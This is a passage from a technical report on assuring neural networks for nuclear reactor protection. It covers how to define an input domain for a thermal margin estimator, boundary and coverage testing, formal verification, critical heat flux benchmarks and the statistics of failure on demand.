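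In this case the engineers can use physics to describe the missing combination. In steady operation, the heat that the coolant carries away matches the reactor's power. With a temperature rise of 34°C at full power, the balance is roughly:

power (%) = flow (%) × (outlet temperature − inlet temperature) / 34

With three pumps running at 70% power, the temperature rise is about 32°C and the two sides of the equation agree. Just after the pump stops, the right-hand side gives 75% while measured power is 100%, a mismatch of 25 percentage points. If the mismatch never exceeds 3 points in the training data, the domain should include that limit, and the engineers will see that they need to simulate pump failures at full power. For combinations of inputs that no simple formula describes, they would need a statistical measure of distance from the training data.

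The ranges also allow impossible combinations. Water at 12 MPa boils at about 325°C, so a reading of liquid coolant at 12 MPa and 340°C would be false.

Rates of change matter because sensors lag. If a temperature sensor responds with a time constant of four seconds and the coolant warms steadily at 2°C a second, the reading settles about 8°C below the true temperature. The same seven readings can therefore occur in a safe steady state or in a fast accident in which the coolant is already hotter. The network receives only the present values, so it cannot distinguish the two.

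Other conditions don't appear in the measurements. If one control rod slips into the core, it can shift power to the fuel on the other side. The power split between the top and bottom of the core and the position reading for the whole group of rods may hardly change, but the hottest fuel has less margin. A new fuel design could have a similar effect. The domain must therefore cover the plant's configuration as well as the network's numerical inputs.

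### What the NRC learned from monitoring sensors

The NRC faced part of this problem more than 25 years ago. US plants were recalibrating safety-related sensors by hand at every refuelling, though fewer than 5% of the sensors they checked needed correction. In 1998 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the industry's research organisation, proposed on-line monitoring instead. Software estimates what each sensor should read, often with a model fitted to past plant data, and a growing difference between the estimate and the reading suggests that the sensor is drifting. Technicians would still calibrate at least one sensor in each redundant group every fuel cycle, and every sensor at least once every eight years.

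In July 2000 the NRC accepted the general concept in a safety evaluation, but set 14 requirements for plants that wanted to use it. The NRC concentrated on what any such system had to achieve, and did not review or endorse either of the algorithms that EPRI had described. The first volume of the NRC's *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment* (2006), written by University of Tennessee researchers, summarizes the requirements.

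Two of the requirements deal with operating range. A plant must leave out instruments that normally operate near the top or bottom of their calibrated span, unless it can justify including them. It must also make an allowance for monitoring at steady full power, which checks a sensor at only one point. EPRI had calculated suitable allowances from more than 6,000 past calibrations. For an instrument outside that study, the plant must either analyse the instrument's own history and its performance in all modes, including start-up, shutdown and sudden trips, or show that the instrument is at least as good as a similar one in the study.

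None of the 14 requirements, as condensed in the review, expressly limits the model's use to the range of its training data. But the Tennessee researchers wrote that predictions outside that range should not be trusted, and that seasonal changes, repairs and equipment failures can all take a plant outside it.

They tested this in the third volume of the NRC's *Technical Review*, published in 2008. They fitted one model to three sensors that measure the water level in the pressurizer, the tank that controls coolant pressure, and another to nine sensors from a reactor protection system. They trained both models on data from high power and then tested them on data from lower power. The models became much less accurate, their uncertainty grew and they were worse at detecting drift. The researchers concluded that no nonlinear model can correctly extrapolate beyond its training region. They also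 distinguished readings beyond the minimum and maximum from readings whose relationships to each other had changed in a different operating mode. The stopped pump is an example of the second kind.

Another of their experiments shows why the domain should include the condition of the sensors. They corrupted the training data for one of the three pressurizer sensors and measured its correlation with a healthy one, which was 0.994 in the original data. The correlation fell to 0.637 when they made the sensor drift, which is easy to spot, but only to 0.974 when they froze it at its average value. Automatic cleaning tools can miss faults like this because the readings look reasonable, so the researchers wanted a named person to inspect the data as well.

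EPRI's *On-Line Monitoring* (2002) addressed the issues raised in the safety evaluation, and the NRC later evaluated another method, submitted in 2020, for extending the calibration intervals of pressure transmitters. In 2025 Dennis told industry that the NRC draws on the 2000 evaluation and the Tennessee review in its approach to modern uses of AI. However, the review is contractors' research, and the evaluation covered a much easier task. If a monitoring model is wrong, technicians may recalibrate a sensor late, but they also calibrate one sensor by hand each cycle, which gives them an independent check. EPRI could also estimate the error away from full power from measurements in thousands of calibrations, but nobody has comparable data from accidents to calculate a similar allowance for the margin estimator.

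### Using simulated accidents

Plants have some real data from outside normal operation. An earlier NRC report on sensor calibration suggested sampling instruments during start-up and shutdown to check them at other points in their range. The margin estimator could also use such records, as well as records from pump failures and sudden shutdowns. But its developers would depend on simulation for serious accidents.

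Simulators can produce a lot of data about one accident, but that data is no evidence about a different accident. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) describes a dataset of 11,000 simulated scenarios, including 1,100 held back for testing. All 11,000 begin with the loss of the cooling water system on which many other safety systems depend. The researchers chose this accident because a risk assessment had found that it contributed heavily to the frequency of plant damage. They gave their models both physical measurements and the on-off states of safety systems and emergency actions, because neither alone was enough to describe how the accident developed.

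*Technical Considerations in the Application of Advanced Condition Monitoring for Inservice Testing* (Godbole, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a research report for the NRC that sets no requirements or guidance. The researchers used data from a simulator of a generic pressurised water reactor to train neural networks with 53 inputs to estimate the size of a leak inside a reactor coolant pump. They prepared separate datasets for the beginning, middle and end of core life, and for leaks of up to 5 and up to 50 gallons a minute. Separating the data by core life is sensible because the same leak may produce different readings as the core ages. They tested the networks on further results from the same simulator, so a mistake in the simulator would appear in both the training and the test data.

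Simulated readings can also be cleaner than real ones. A simulation has no sensor noise, lag, drift or differences in when readings arrive unless developers add them. A generic simulator won't reproduce the pipe lengths and pump behaviour of a particular plant, and simulated operators may respond faster or more consistently than real ones.

An applicant could document how the simulator differs from the plant by simulating events that the plant has experienced. For each event, the engineers would plot the simulated and recorded measurements together and report the largest differences, including those in timing. They would have to set these records aside before tuning the simulator, because a record used for tuning is no longer an independent check. According to *An Applied Strategy for Using Empirical and Hybrid Models*, engineers use plant data to tune physics models, and use physics models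 to train and test data-fitted models.

The comparison would not cover the thermal margin itself, because no plant instrument measures it. The engineers would have to rely on laboratory experiments with heated rods instead. Suppose they conclude from these experiments that the simulator may overstate the margin by up to 4 percentage points, and suppose the network matches the simulator to within 3 points. The simulator uses the same equations every time, so its error may always be in the same direction. In one method for setting shutdown thresholds that the NRC's review describes, engineers combine independent random errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, but add biases directly. Adding the simulator's 4-point bias to the network's 3-point error gives 7 points, whereas treating both as independent random errors would give √(3² + 4²) = 5 points. If the reactor must shut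 down before the true margin falls below 10%, the engineers would have to raise the threshold from 15% to 17%.

### How aviation and road transport define a domain

Aircraft and car engineers already write documents of this kind. They use the term operational design domain for the conditions in which an automated system, or an AI component within it, is designed to work.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is turning the idea into regulatory material. In November 2025, it opened a three-month consultation on what it calls detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (AIN, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, 2025). It presented this proposal to aviation authorities in September, along with a proposed third issue of its AI concept paper (EASA, 2026). An earlier version of the concept paper already had a section on operational domains.

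*Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (2025) centres its approach to assuring AI on three linked definitions from EASA's scheme. The concept of operations describes who will use the system and for what. The operational domain gives the operating conditions for the whole system, and the operational design domain gives those for the AI component. For a system that helps pilots find a runway, the operational domain might include landing in light rain, while the component's domain would specify how large, bright and sharp the runway must be in the camera image.

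Translating assumptions about the whole system into a domain for the component is difficult, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on how to do it. The paper proposes a method that keeps the definitions at different levels traceable to each other. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) distinguishes in-domain inputs, which fit the defined input space, from in-distribution inputs, which also fit what the developers considered during machine learning. The system around the component has to ensure that inputs are both.

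Adelard's overview of recent standards includes ISO/PAS 8800:2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) document on safety and AI in road vehicles. A separate standard, ISO 34503, sorts the conditions for automated driving into scenery (such as the type of road), environmental conditions (such as rain) and dynamic elements (such as traffic). A manufacturer can use these headings to state that a system works only on motorways, in daylight and below a certain speed.

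Nuclear applicants could borrow the separate domains for the system and the component, the traceability between those domains, and the standard headings. A reactor has an advantage over a car because its main conditions are physical quantities that the plant already measures, whereas a car may need another AI component to recognise heavy rain or roadworks.

The main difference is that a car's automated system can avoid operating outside its domain, while a reactor protection system has to work in accident conditions. A driver can leave the automated system off in snow, and many systems can hand back control or stop the car when conditions worsen. A manufacturer can therefore make a car's domain as small as it likes, at some commercial cost, but the accident analysis sets a minimum size for a protection system's domain. Car makers can also widen a domain gradually with data from large fleets,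 while reactor owners can't collect accident data that way.

### Can anyone write a complete domain for images?

The weld inspection system in ONR's sandbox takes X-ray images rather than seven measurements. An image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has a million inputs, and each may take any value from black to white. Setting minimum and maximum values for each pixel would be useless, because a photograph of a cat would also fall within them. Nobody could list every harmless mark that might appear on a weld either.

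The objection is correct that the definition cannot be complete, but inspectors can still describe how an image was produced. A domain for weld images could specify the metal, its thickness, the welding method, the X-ray energy, the detector, the viewing angle, and the types and sizes of defect. Adelard says that training data should represent both the types of item the system will encounter and how common each type is. A developer can check the training data against this list and might find, for example, that it contains no images of cracks in thick welds.

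A condition that nobody thought to list, such as a scratch on the detector, could still cause an error. An incomplete domain may be good enough for weld inspection, where a person can check the result, but it would be much harder to accept for a camera that could stop a reactor automatically. The margin estimator has a milder version of the same problem, because someone might overlook a condition, such as the slipped control rod, that changes the right answer without changing the inputs.

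### What guidance could ask for

Guidance could require an applicant to submit the domain as a controlled document, which nobody may change without review. For the margin estimator, it might contain these entries:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Function and plant states | Demands a shutdown on low thermal margin whenever power is above 10% |
| Range of each measurement | Pressure from 12.5 to 17.5 MPa, with the sensor's accuracy and delay |
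| Combinations | Measured power and the heat balance differ by no more than 30 percentage points |
| Rates of change | Coolant temperature changes by no more than 2°C a second |
| Configuration | Named fuel design, all four pumps running at the start, no control rod out of line |
| Sensor condition | All seven readings valid and no sensor overdue for calibration |
| Source of the data | Simulator version, plant events used to check it, and a possible 4-point overstatement of the margin |
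| Gaps | Pressure below 12.5 MPa, covered by the conventional low-pressure shutdown |
| Changes that require a new review | New fuel, a replaced pump or sensor type, or a different low-pressure threshold |

The limit of 30 points for the heat balance assumes that the engineers have added the missing pump failures to the training data. The documentation should list the accidents that require each limit and the training cases that support it, so that a reviewer can check both.

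Guidance would also need a criterion for deciding whether the domain is large enough. It could require the applicant to trace every accident in which the plant relies on the estimator, from the first disturbance until the control rods are inserted. At each moment, either the plant's condition would have to lie inside the domain or the document would have to name the other equipment that will shut the reactor down.

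## Testing at and beyond the boundary of the input domain

Once the margin estimator has a documented input domain, engineers can test the estimator inside, at the edges of and outside that domain. Existing guidance for conventional software covers how to plan and record such tests.

### What current guidance asks of software tests

Four of the US NRC's regulatory guides deal with testing and related work. All four date from July 2013, and they were still the current versions in February 2026, according to the NRC's online list, *Power Reactors (Division 1)*.

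| Guide | Subject | Standard it endorses |
|---|---|---|
| 1.168, revision 2 | Verification, validation, reviews and audits | IEEE 1012-2004 and IEEE 1028-2008 |
| 1.169, revision 1 | Configuration management (control of versions) | IEEE 828-2005 |
| 1.170, revision 1 | Test documentation | IEEE 829-2008 |
| 1.171, revision 1 | Testing of individual software units | ANSI/IEEE 1008-1987 |

Much of this also applies to a neural network. The NRC accepts the test documentation that guide 1.170 describes as a method for licensees to meet its rules on reliability and design quality. Version control, the subject of the NRC's *Configuration Management Plans for Digital Computer Software Used in Safety Systems*, matters even more for a network than for ordinary code, because a test result applies only to the exact weights that the engineers tested.

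The guides are less likely to help an applicant decide how many tests are enough or where to place them. The newest standard they endorse dates from 2008, and the NRC's *Software Unit Testing for Digital Computer Software Used in Safety Systems* (2013) endorses one from 1987. A December 2023 review concluded that the NRC should revise guide 1.168, but the 2013 version was still in place more than two years later.

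Eleven nuclear regulators also maintain a Common Position on licensing safety-critical software, last revised in 2022. The NRC is not a member of the group but reprinted the document in May, without making it US guidance. Birla (2026), in *(Availability of) An International Report on Safety Critical Software for Nuclear Reactors*, explains that the NRC added two appendices to help its staff use the document as a technical reference when they change the agency's guidance.

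### Boundary tests

A boundary test uses inputs at, just inside or just outside the edge of the input domain. Testers of conventional code test this way at every threshold in the program. For the rule that requires a shutdown if pressure stays below 13 MPa for half a second, the programmer might have written "at or below" instead of "below", or let the timer run one cycle too long. A tester therefore tries 12.99, 13.00 and 13.01 MPa, and holds the pressure below 13 MPa for slightly less and slightly more than half a second. Since the code treats every pressure below 13 MPa alike, it is unlikely to fail further from the threshold if these tests pass.

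Adelard points out that this reasoning works only if testers can identify the boundaries and predict the behaviour between them. The margin estimator's input domain has stated limits, but nobody can predict from test results alone how the network will behave on inputs between two tested ones. According to Adelard, AI algorithms have shown defects far from any expected boundary.

Two of the network's 16 units are enough to hide such a defect. Suppose that together they add this to the estimate, where p is the pressure in megapascals:

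4 × [tanh(50(p − 13.2)) − tanh(50(p − 13.3))]

At 13.0 and 13.5 MPa the two terms cancel almost exactly, and tests at those pressures pass. At 13.25 MPa they add nearly 8 percentage points. A true margin of 10% would then appear as 18%, above even the raised threshold of 17%, so the network would not trigger a shutdown. The two test results do not rule out such a narrow spike, although training on smooth data rarely produces one and developers can discourage it by penalising large weights.

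Boundary tests are still worth running. They show whether the network is accurate up to the edge of its domain, where there are often few training cases. They are also fully effective on the check that decides whether an input is inside the domain, if that check is ordinary code. The check should accept 12.51 MPa and reject 12.49 MPa.

Testing just inside and just outside both ends of each of the seven ranges takes 28 tests if the other six measurements stay at their full-power values, but some of those inputs are physically impossible. For example, with the outlet temperature at its lower limit of 272°C and the inlet at its usual 292°C, the coolant would leave the core colder than it entered. Simulated accidents provide more useful boundary points. The engineers can follow each accident until a measurement, a combination of measurements or a rate of change leaves the domain, then test the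 inputs just before and just after that moment.

### How much of the domain the tests reach

Testers of conventional code often measure how much of it their tests have run. *Assured Autonomy*, a presentation to an NRC workshop by Kuhn, a researcher at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of life-critical aviation software. Its testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. By Kuhn's figures, verification takes 88% of the effort on such software, compared with about half for consumer software.

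These measures are useless for the margin estimator. Its code multiplies, adds and applies the S-shaped curve in the same order every time, so a single test runs every line and scores 100%. NIST describes neural networks in general as difficult, if not impossible, to test with such measures.

Neuron coverage is meant to get around this by counting the internal units that at least one test switches on. Suppose a unit is on when its output is positive, the network works with each measurement's distance from its average, and the added constants are small. If an input leaves a unit negative, reversing the sign of every distance then makes that unit positive. Two tests can therefore switch on all 16 units and score 100% while leaving almost the whole domain untested. Kuhn considers neuron coverage an indirect measure and finds it unclear how closely it relates to accuracy.

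NIST's *Autonomous Systems Assurance* (2016) measures the inputs directly, using combinatorial coverage, which is the share of valid combinations of values that appear in a set of tests. For continuous measurements such as pressure, testers must first divide the range into bins, as *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) notes. Kuhn gives an example with four on-off inputs and four tests. The inputs form six pairs, and each pair can take four values (00, 01, 10 and 11), which makes 24 combinations. The tests include 19 of them, or 79%.

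For the margin estimator, ten bins per measurement give 10⁷, or 10 million, cells. The seven measurements form 21 pairs with 100 combinations each, and 35 groups of three with 1,000 combinations each. A steady-state record of 14,878 readings, the size of one in an NRC pump study, could reach at most 0.15% of the cells, even if every reading fell in a different one. Steady readings would do far worse, because they fall in the same few cells again and again. Suppose each measurement stays within two neighbouring bins:

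| What the engineers count | Total | Most that the steady record can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 10,000,000 | 128 (0.001%) |
| Combinations of two measurements | 2,100 | 84 (4%) |
| Combinations of three measurements | 35,000 | 280 (0.8%) |

Running the plant at full power for another decade would not change the right-hand column.

Chosen tests do much better, since each one covers 21 pairs. Covering all pairs takes at least 100 tests, and covering all groups of three takes at least 1,000. Pair coverage would expose a gap such as the missing combination of full power and three-pump flow. However, 100 tests reach only 0.001% of the cells. Even a test in every cell could miss a defect such as the spike between 13.2 and 13.3 MPa, because it lies within a single pressure bin 0.5 MPa wide.

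The score also depends on which combinations count as valid. Testers should exclude physically impossible ones, such as liquid coolant well above its boiling point. But a vendor could raise its score by wrongly labelling difficult combinations as impossible, so a reviewer would need the list of exclusions and the physical reason for each.

Engineers can use the same counting to compare two sets of data. Kuhn describes models that detect aircraft in satellite images. A model trained on 21,151 images of Southern California did worse on images of Northern California, but one trained on only 10,849 northern images did no worse on southern ones. The researchers described each image by 12 features, each divided into three bins. Of the pairs of values in the northern images, 12% never appeared in the southern ones, while only 2% of the southern pairs were missing from the northern images. This difference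 fits the results, but one pair of datasets is weak evidence for a general rule, and NIST (2021) introduced these difference measures as research tools. A reviewer could still use them to calculate what share of the combinations in the simulated accidents is missing from the training data.

A tester needs to try a combination of inputs only once to find a fault it triggers in conventional code. A network learns through repetition, so Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that a combination that appears only once in its training data may have no effect on its behaviour. In their pilot study, uneven frequencies of combinations sometimes improved performance and sometimes reduced it, and adding data did not necessarily help. Coverage seems more dependable for choosing difficult tests than for building training data. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial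 Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) used it on images of handwritten digits to select test sets that stress a model.

Cells and pairs also describe only a single moment, and the estimator can receive the same seven readings in a steady state and in a fast accident. Scenario coverage counts whole situations instead. A catalogue for the margin estimator might list 12 initiating events, three stages of core life, four starting power levels and eight sensor conditions (all healthy, or any one of the seven faulty), which makes 1,152 scenarios. A carefully chosen set of 96 is enough to include every pair of entries from different lists, such as each initiating event with each sensor fault.

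This measure suits nuclear plants well because the accident analysis already supplies much of the catalogue, though the score does not reflect accidents missing from the catalogue. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) applied the same kind of selection to images with labelled properties, such as a person's age group. It spread the tests roughly evenly over the catalogue, regardless of how common each situation was, so the share of such tests that a system passes does not measure its reliability in service.

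### Formal verification

If engineers know how fast the estimate can change, they can use the tests to limit what it could be between the tested pressures. The S-shaped curve never has a slope greater than 1, so for each unit they can multiply the weight on pressure by the weight on the unit's output, ignore the sign, and add up the 16 results. The estimate cannot change with pressure faster than this total. Suppose the total is 20 percentage points per megapascal and the tests are 0.1 MPa apart. Every pressure in between is within 0.05 MPa of a test, so the estimate there is within 1 point of a tested value. For the network with the spike, the total is at least 400, so the same tests could guarantee no better than 20 points.

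Formal verification extends this idea from one measurement to a whole region. A program calculates limits on the output that hold for every input in the region. Take a toy network with one input, x, the number of megapascals by which pressure exceeds 13:

estimate = 10 + 5 tanh(x) − 3 tanh(2x − 1)

The engineers want to prove that the estimate stays below 15% for every x from 0 to 1. Over that range, tanh(x) lies between 0 and 0.76, and tanh(2x − 1) lies between −0.76 and 0.76. Taking the worst value of each gives an upper bound of 10 + 5 × 0.76 + 3 × 0.76 = 16.1, which is above 15. But no single pressure produces both worst values, so the program splits the range at x = 0.5 and recalculates the bound for each half. The bound is now 10 + 5 × 0.46 + 3 × 0.76 = 14.6 for the lower half and 10 + 5 × 0.76 = 13.8 for the upper half. Both are below 15, which proves the property for every pressure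 in the range, including untested ones.

For the margin estimator, halving each of the seven ranges four times gives 16⁷ boxes, or about 268 million. Each box needs only a few hundred multiplications. At a million boxes a second, a computer would finish in about four and a half minutes, although some boxes might need further splitting.

Computing time rises steeply with the number of inputs. With 20 inputs and equally small boxes, the same method would take about 38 billion years. Practical tools save time by splitting boxes only where the limits are too loose, but they cannot search every possible image. For image networks, engineers usually prove something narrower, for example that small changes to one picture will not change the answer. Such a proof does not cover other pictures. Kuhn lists formal proofs as possible for some parts of autonomous systems, but limited.

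For a network as small as the margin estimator, deciding what to prove may be harder than proving it. Ideally the engineers would prove that the estimate is always within three points of the true margin, but no simple formula gives the true margin. They could prove that the network stays within three points of a table of simulated results, but if the simulator overstates the margin, the proof will hold and the estimate will still be too high. They could also prove that the estimate never rises when flow falls and all other readings stay the same. That is useful only if physics requires it throughout the region, which the proof itself does not show.

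A proof also doesn't cover conditions that the inputs leave out, such as the slipped control rod. It applies only to the weights that the engineers analysed, and only if they allowed for rounding in the plant's computer. Even so, a proof over the whole domain would be much stronger evidence than any practical number of tests, and regulators could reasonably ask for one in their guidance where the network is small enough.

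### A benchmark beyond the training range

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) has run a large experiment on how learned models perform outside their training data. The models predict critical heat flux, the heat flow per unit area at which boiling water stops cooling a surface properly and the surface's temperature climbs. The thermal margin in the estimator example is measured against this limit.

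*Benchmark on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing* (Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and preliminary results of a benchmark for models that predict critical heat flux. Participants trained their models on 24,579 public measurements from 59 sources, collected over 60 years in uniformly heated vertical tubes. They then predicted the critical heat flux for 560 more measurements without seeing the answers. About 250 of these lay outside the training range. In 219 cases, the tube was wider than the training maximum of 16 mm, and the widest was 37.5 mm. In another 34, the flow was above 8,000 kilograms per square metre per second, compared with a training maximum of 7,694, and the highest was 18,580. The organisers received 48 models from 31 institutions and compared them with a lookup table that engineers already use.

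On the public data, the best models cut the lookup table's error measures by a factor of three to five. The factor was two to three on the blind points inside the training range and at most two in the wide tubes. The table does not extend to the highest flows, so no comparison was possible there.

The models' accuracy fell considerably outside the training range, and neural networks lost the most accuracy in the wide tubes. Tree-based models, which sort inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions, seemed to lose less, possibly because their output levels off outside the range instead of following a trend. An estimate that levels off can still be dangerously wrong in an accident.

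Le Corre and colleagues also varied one input at a time and plotted all the models' predictions together. The predictions differed widely where there were no measurements, even at points inside the range of the training data.

The full results are scheduled for the end of 2026, according to the NEA's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing*. A further phase will cover ring-shaped channels and then bundles of rods like those in a reactor, with the first submissions due in September 2027.

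*Assessment of Machine Learning–Based Critical Heat Flux Models* (Furlong, de Melo Monteiro et al., 2026) applied models trained on tube data to 4,863 rod-bundle experiments. In 67.0% of the experiments, every input was between its minimum and maximum in the tube data, but only 48.7% of the experiments were inside the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains the training points. When heated length was added as an input, the share inside the hull fell to 35.6%. Without heated length, the median distance from a bundle experiment to the nearest training point was 0.692 on a standardised scale, almost 30 times the typical spacing between training points.

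| Method | Median error in tubes | Median error in bundles | Bundle predictions wrong by more than 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 11.9% | 23.5% | 45.7% |
| Lookup table with a learned correction | 6.9% | 15.5% | 29.1% |
| Neural network | 7.6% | 20.2% | 38.7% |
| Neural network that also uses heated length | 5.4% | 18.3% | 32.0% |

The learned models lost proportionally more accuracy than the lookup table but were still more accurate. Part of the increase in error probably comes from the flow code that calculated conditions inside the bundles, rather than from unfamiliar inputs. All the methods underestimated the critical heat flux more often than they overestimated it, which is the safer direction. The method with the lowest median error was still off by more than 25% in 29% of cases, so a safety function would need a large margin to cover such errors.

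Another 72 experiments are missing from these results because the flow calculation did not converge. About 85% of them had low flow, where roughly a quarter of the runs failed, compared with about 1% elsewhere. Furlong and colleagues report these failures, and guidance could require applicants to do the same, since failed runs may be concentrated in the conditions where a model most needs testing.

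An applicant can run a smaller version of this experiment on its own data. *On the prediction of critical heat flux* (2019) describes training models only on flows below a cutoff and testing them above it, with the cutoff lowered in steps from 5,000 to 800 kilograms per square metre per second. For the margin estimator, the engineers could remove all training cases below 13.5 MPa, retrain the network and plot its error as pressure falls from 13.5 to 12.5 MPa. The curve would roughly indicate how quickly the real network's error might grow below 12.5 MPa, provided the physics does not change there.

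### Tests where the system should reject the input

Outside the input domain, testers should judge the system on whether it rejects the input and responds safely within a stated time, not on the accuracy of the network's estimate. A system that accepts the input fails even if the estimate is right. Adelard observes that in most applications a person has to define or review the answer to each test of an AI component. Tests outside the domain take less work in this respect because the testers always know the right response.

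Adelard wants developers to understand how a component will behave on data outside the range or profile of its training data, but does not set out a test plan. One for the margin estimator might look like this:

| Kind of test | Examples | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor faults | The flow reading drops to zero, freezes or drifts | Reject the input before the error can hide a low margin |
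| Equipment faults missing from the training data | A control rod slips, or debris blocks part of the core | Reject the input, or shut down through other named equipment |
| Accident states beyond the domain | Pressure keeps falling below 12.5 MPa after a large pipe break | Shut down through the conventional low-pressure rule, whatever the estimate |
| Corrupted data | Swapped signals, wrong units, old values or missing numbers | Reject the input before the estimate reaches the shutdown logic |

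Some of these tests would expose weaknesses in the domain itself. Suppose the flow reading freezes at 100% and one pump then stops, so that true flow falls to 75%. With the reactor still at full power, the temperature rise across the core climbs from 34°C towards 45°C. The heat balance, calculated from the false flow reading, climbs from 100% towards 133%. The domain allows a mismatch of 30 percentage points, which the heat balance exceeds only when the temperature rise passes 44.2°C. This takes about five seconds if the outlet temperature climbs at 2°C a second, the fastest rate in the domain, and longer with the sensor delay. Until then the network uses a flow reading that is a third too high, and it may overstate the margin.

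The engineers cannot simply tighten the limit, because they set it at 30 points so that the system would accept readings from real pump failures. They would need another check, such as a comparison between redundant flow sensors.

The reactor's power can also affect whether the system catches a fault. If a technician swaps the inlet and outlet temperature signals, the system rejects them at full power because an inlet reading of 326°C is out of range. At 10% power, the true temperatures are about 292°C and 295°C, and both readings stay within range when swapped. The heat balance comes to −10% instead of 10%, but the system accepts the readings because the mismatch is only 20 percentage points. Testers should therefore repeat each fault at several power levels.

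A missing value can pass a range check that looks correct. Computers often represent missing values as NaN ("not a number"), and testing whether NaN is above or below a number always returns false. A check that rejects any pressure "below 12.5 or above 17.5" will therefore let NaN through. The network's estimate will then also be NaN, so the shutdown logic's test for an estimate below the threshold will return false. A check that accepts only pressures "at least 12.5 and at most 17.5" will reject NaN.

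The slipped control rod scenario requires a test of the whole plant system, because no check on the seven readings can reliably detect the slip. The test passes only if something else detects it, such as a position sensor on each rod.

The plan should also include unusual inputs that the system must accept, such as a real pump failure at full power with working sensors. Otherwise a system that rejected everything would pass every test. Testers should report results for each kind of fault separately. If 990 tests with dead sensors pass and all 10 with frozen sensors fail, the overall pass rate is 99%, but the system has no protection against frozen sensors.

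Someone other than the developer should choose part of the test set and keep it secret until the network is final, as the NEA's organisers did with their blind measurements. If the developer uses a failed secret test to correct the network, the testers need a new secret test of the same kind.

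## What test results can show about the probability of failure

Engineers measure a protection system's reliability by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when called on. For the margin estimator, a demand is any event in which the true margin would fall below 10% without a shutdown, and a failure is a shutdown that comes too late or not at all. In statistical testing, they simulate many randomly chosen demands and count the failures. The arithmetic is the same as for other software, but its assumptions are harder to defend for a neural network.

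### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of demands. It passes each test with probability 1 − p, so it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The engineers want a system that bad to have only a small chance, a, of passing them all:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ a

Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the number of tests:

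n ≥ ln(a) / ln(1 − p)

The confidence is 1 − a. Every test must pass.

| Claimed probability of failure on demand | Tests for 50% confidence | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

A confidence of 95% means that a system that misses the claim had at most a 5% chance of passing, not that the system has a 95% chance of meeting the claim. The difference matters when a vendor trains one network after another. Suppose 20 versions all fail on exactly 1 in 1,000 demands, and the vendor runs 2,995 fresh tests on each. The chance that at least one version passes by luck is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

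*A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) states that if conventional protection software fails a test, engineers correct it and restart testing from zero. The same rule should apply to a neural network, since retraining can change its output for every input. A reviewer would also need to know how many earlier versions failed.

### Independent tests and a reliable judge

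The formula assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose the engineers simulate 300 accidents and make 100 slightly different copies of each, which gives 30,000 tests. If the network responds the same way to every copy of an accident, they have only 300 independent tests. At 95% confidence, these support a claimed failure probability of about 1 in 100, not 1 in 10,000.

Software that remembers earlier inputs can also break this assumption. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) gives the example of a program with a counter that overflows on the 65,536th run. The program would pass 65,535 tests, more than enough to claim a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 at 99% confidence, and then fail. Protection systems largely avoid this problem because operators reset them after each shutdown, and testers can do the same before each test. The margin estimator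 uses only the present readings, but some neural networks carry information from one moment to the next.

Each test also needs a check of whether the system passed. Bishop and Povyakalo consider this relatively easy for a conventional protection system, because every simulated accident should end in a shutdown. For the margin estimator, the shutdown must also come before the true margin falls below 10%, and the only source for the true margin is the physics simulation. If the check misses half of all failures at random, the engineers need about twice as many tests. But if the simulation overstates the margin in one type of accident, the check may pass every late shutdown in that type, and running more tests will not reveal the error.

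### When real demands differ from the tests

Statistical tests have to follow the demand profile, meaning the mix of events that will require the system to act and how often each occurs. Boundary tests and tests chosen for coverage therefore don't count towards the 29,956 tests, however useful they are for finding faults.

Random tests that follow the profile include few severe accidents, because such accidents are rare. Suppose large pipe breaks make up 1 in 10,000 demands. A random set of 29,956 tests will contain about three of them, and has a 5% chance of containing none. If there are three and the network passes them all, the engineers can say with 95% confidence only that it fails on fewer than 63% of large breaks. A network can therefore have a low average probability of failure and still nearly always fail in the worst accident. A regulator could ask for a separate claim, with its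 own tests, for each type of severe accident.

A change in the profile can invalidate a claim even if every input is familiar. Suppose the network fails on 1 in 1,000 pump failures that begin at low power. If these pump failures make up 2% of demands, they contribute 0.00002 to the probability of failure. If the owner then runs the reactor at low power more often and they rise to 30% of demands, they contribute 0.0003, which is three times a target of 1 in 10,000. For this reason, Adelard wants the description of an AI system's operating environment to include the distribution of inputs as well as their limits. The margin estimator's domain document would also need to list the expected frequency of each type of demand.

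Unfamiliar inputs do more damage. If a fraction u of demands falls outside the tested profile, the overall probability of failure is:

p = (1 − u) × p(inside) + u × p(outside)

Suppose 1% of demands fall outside the profile used for testing, and the component fails on half of those. These failures alone add 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 to the probability of failure per demand, which is fifty times a target of 1 in 10,000. The tests provide no information about this contribution because none of them came from outside the profile.

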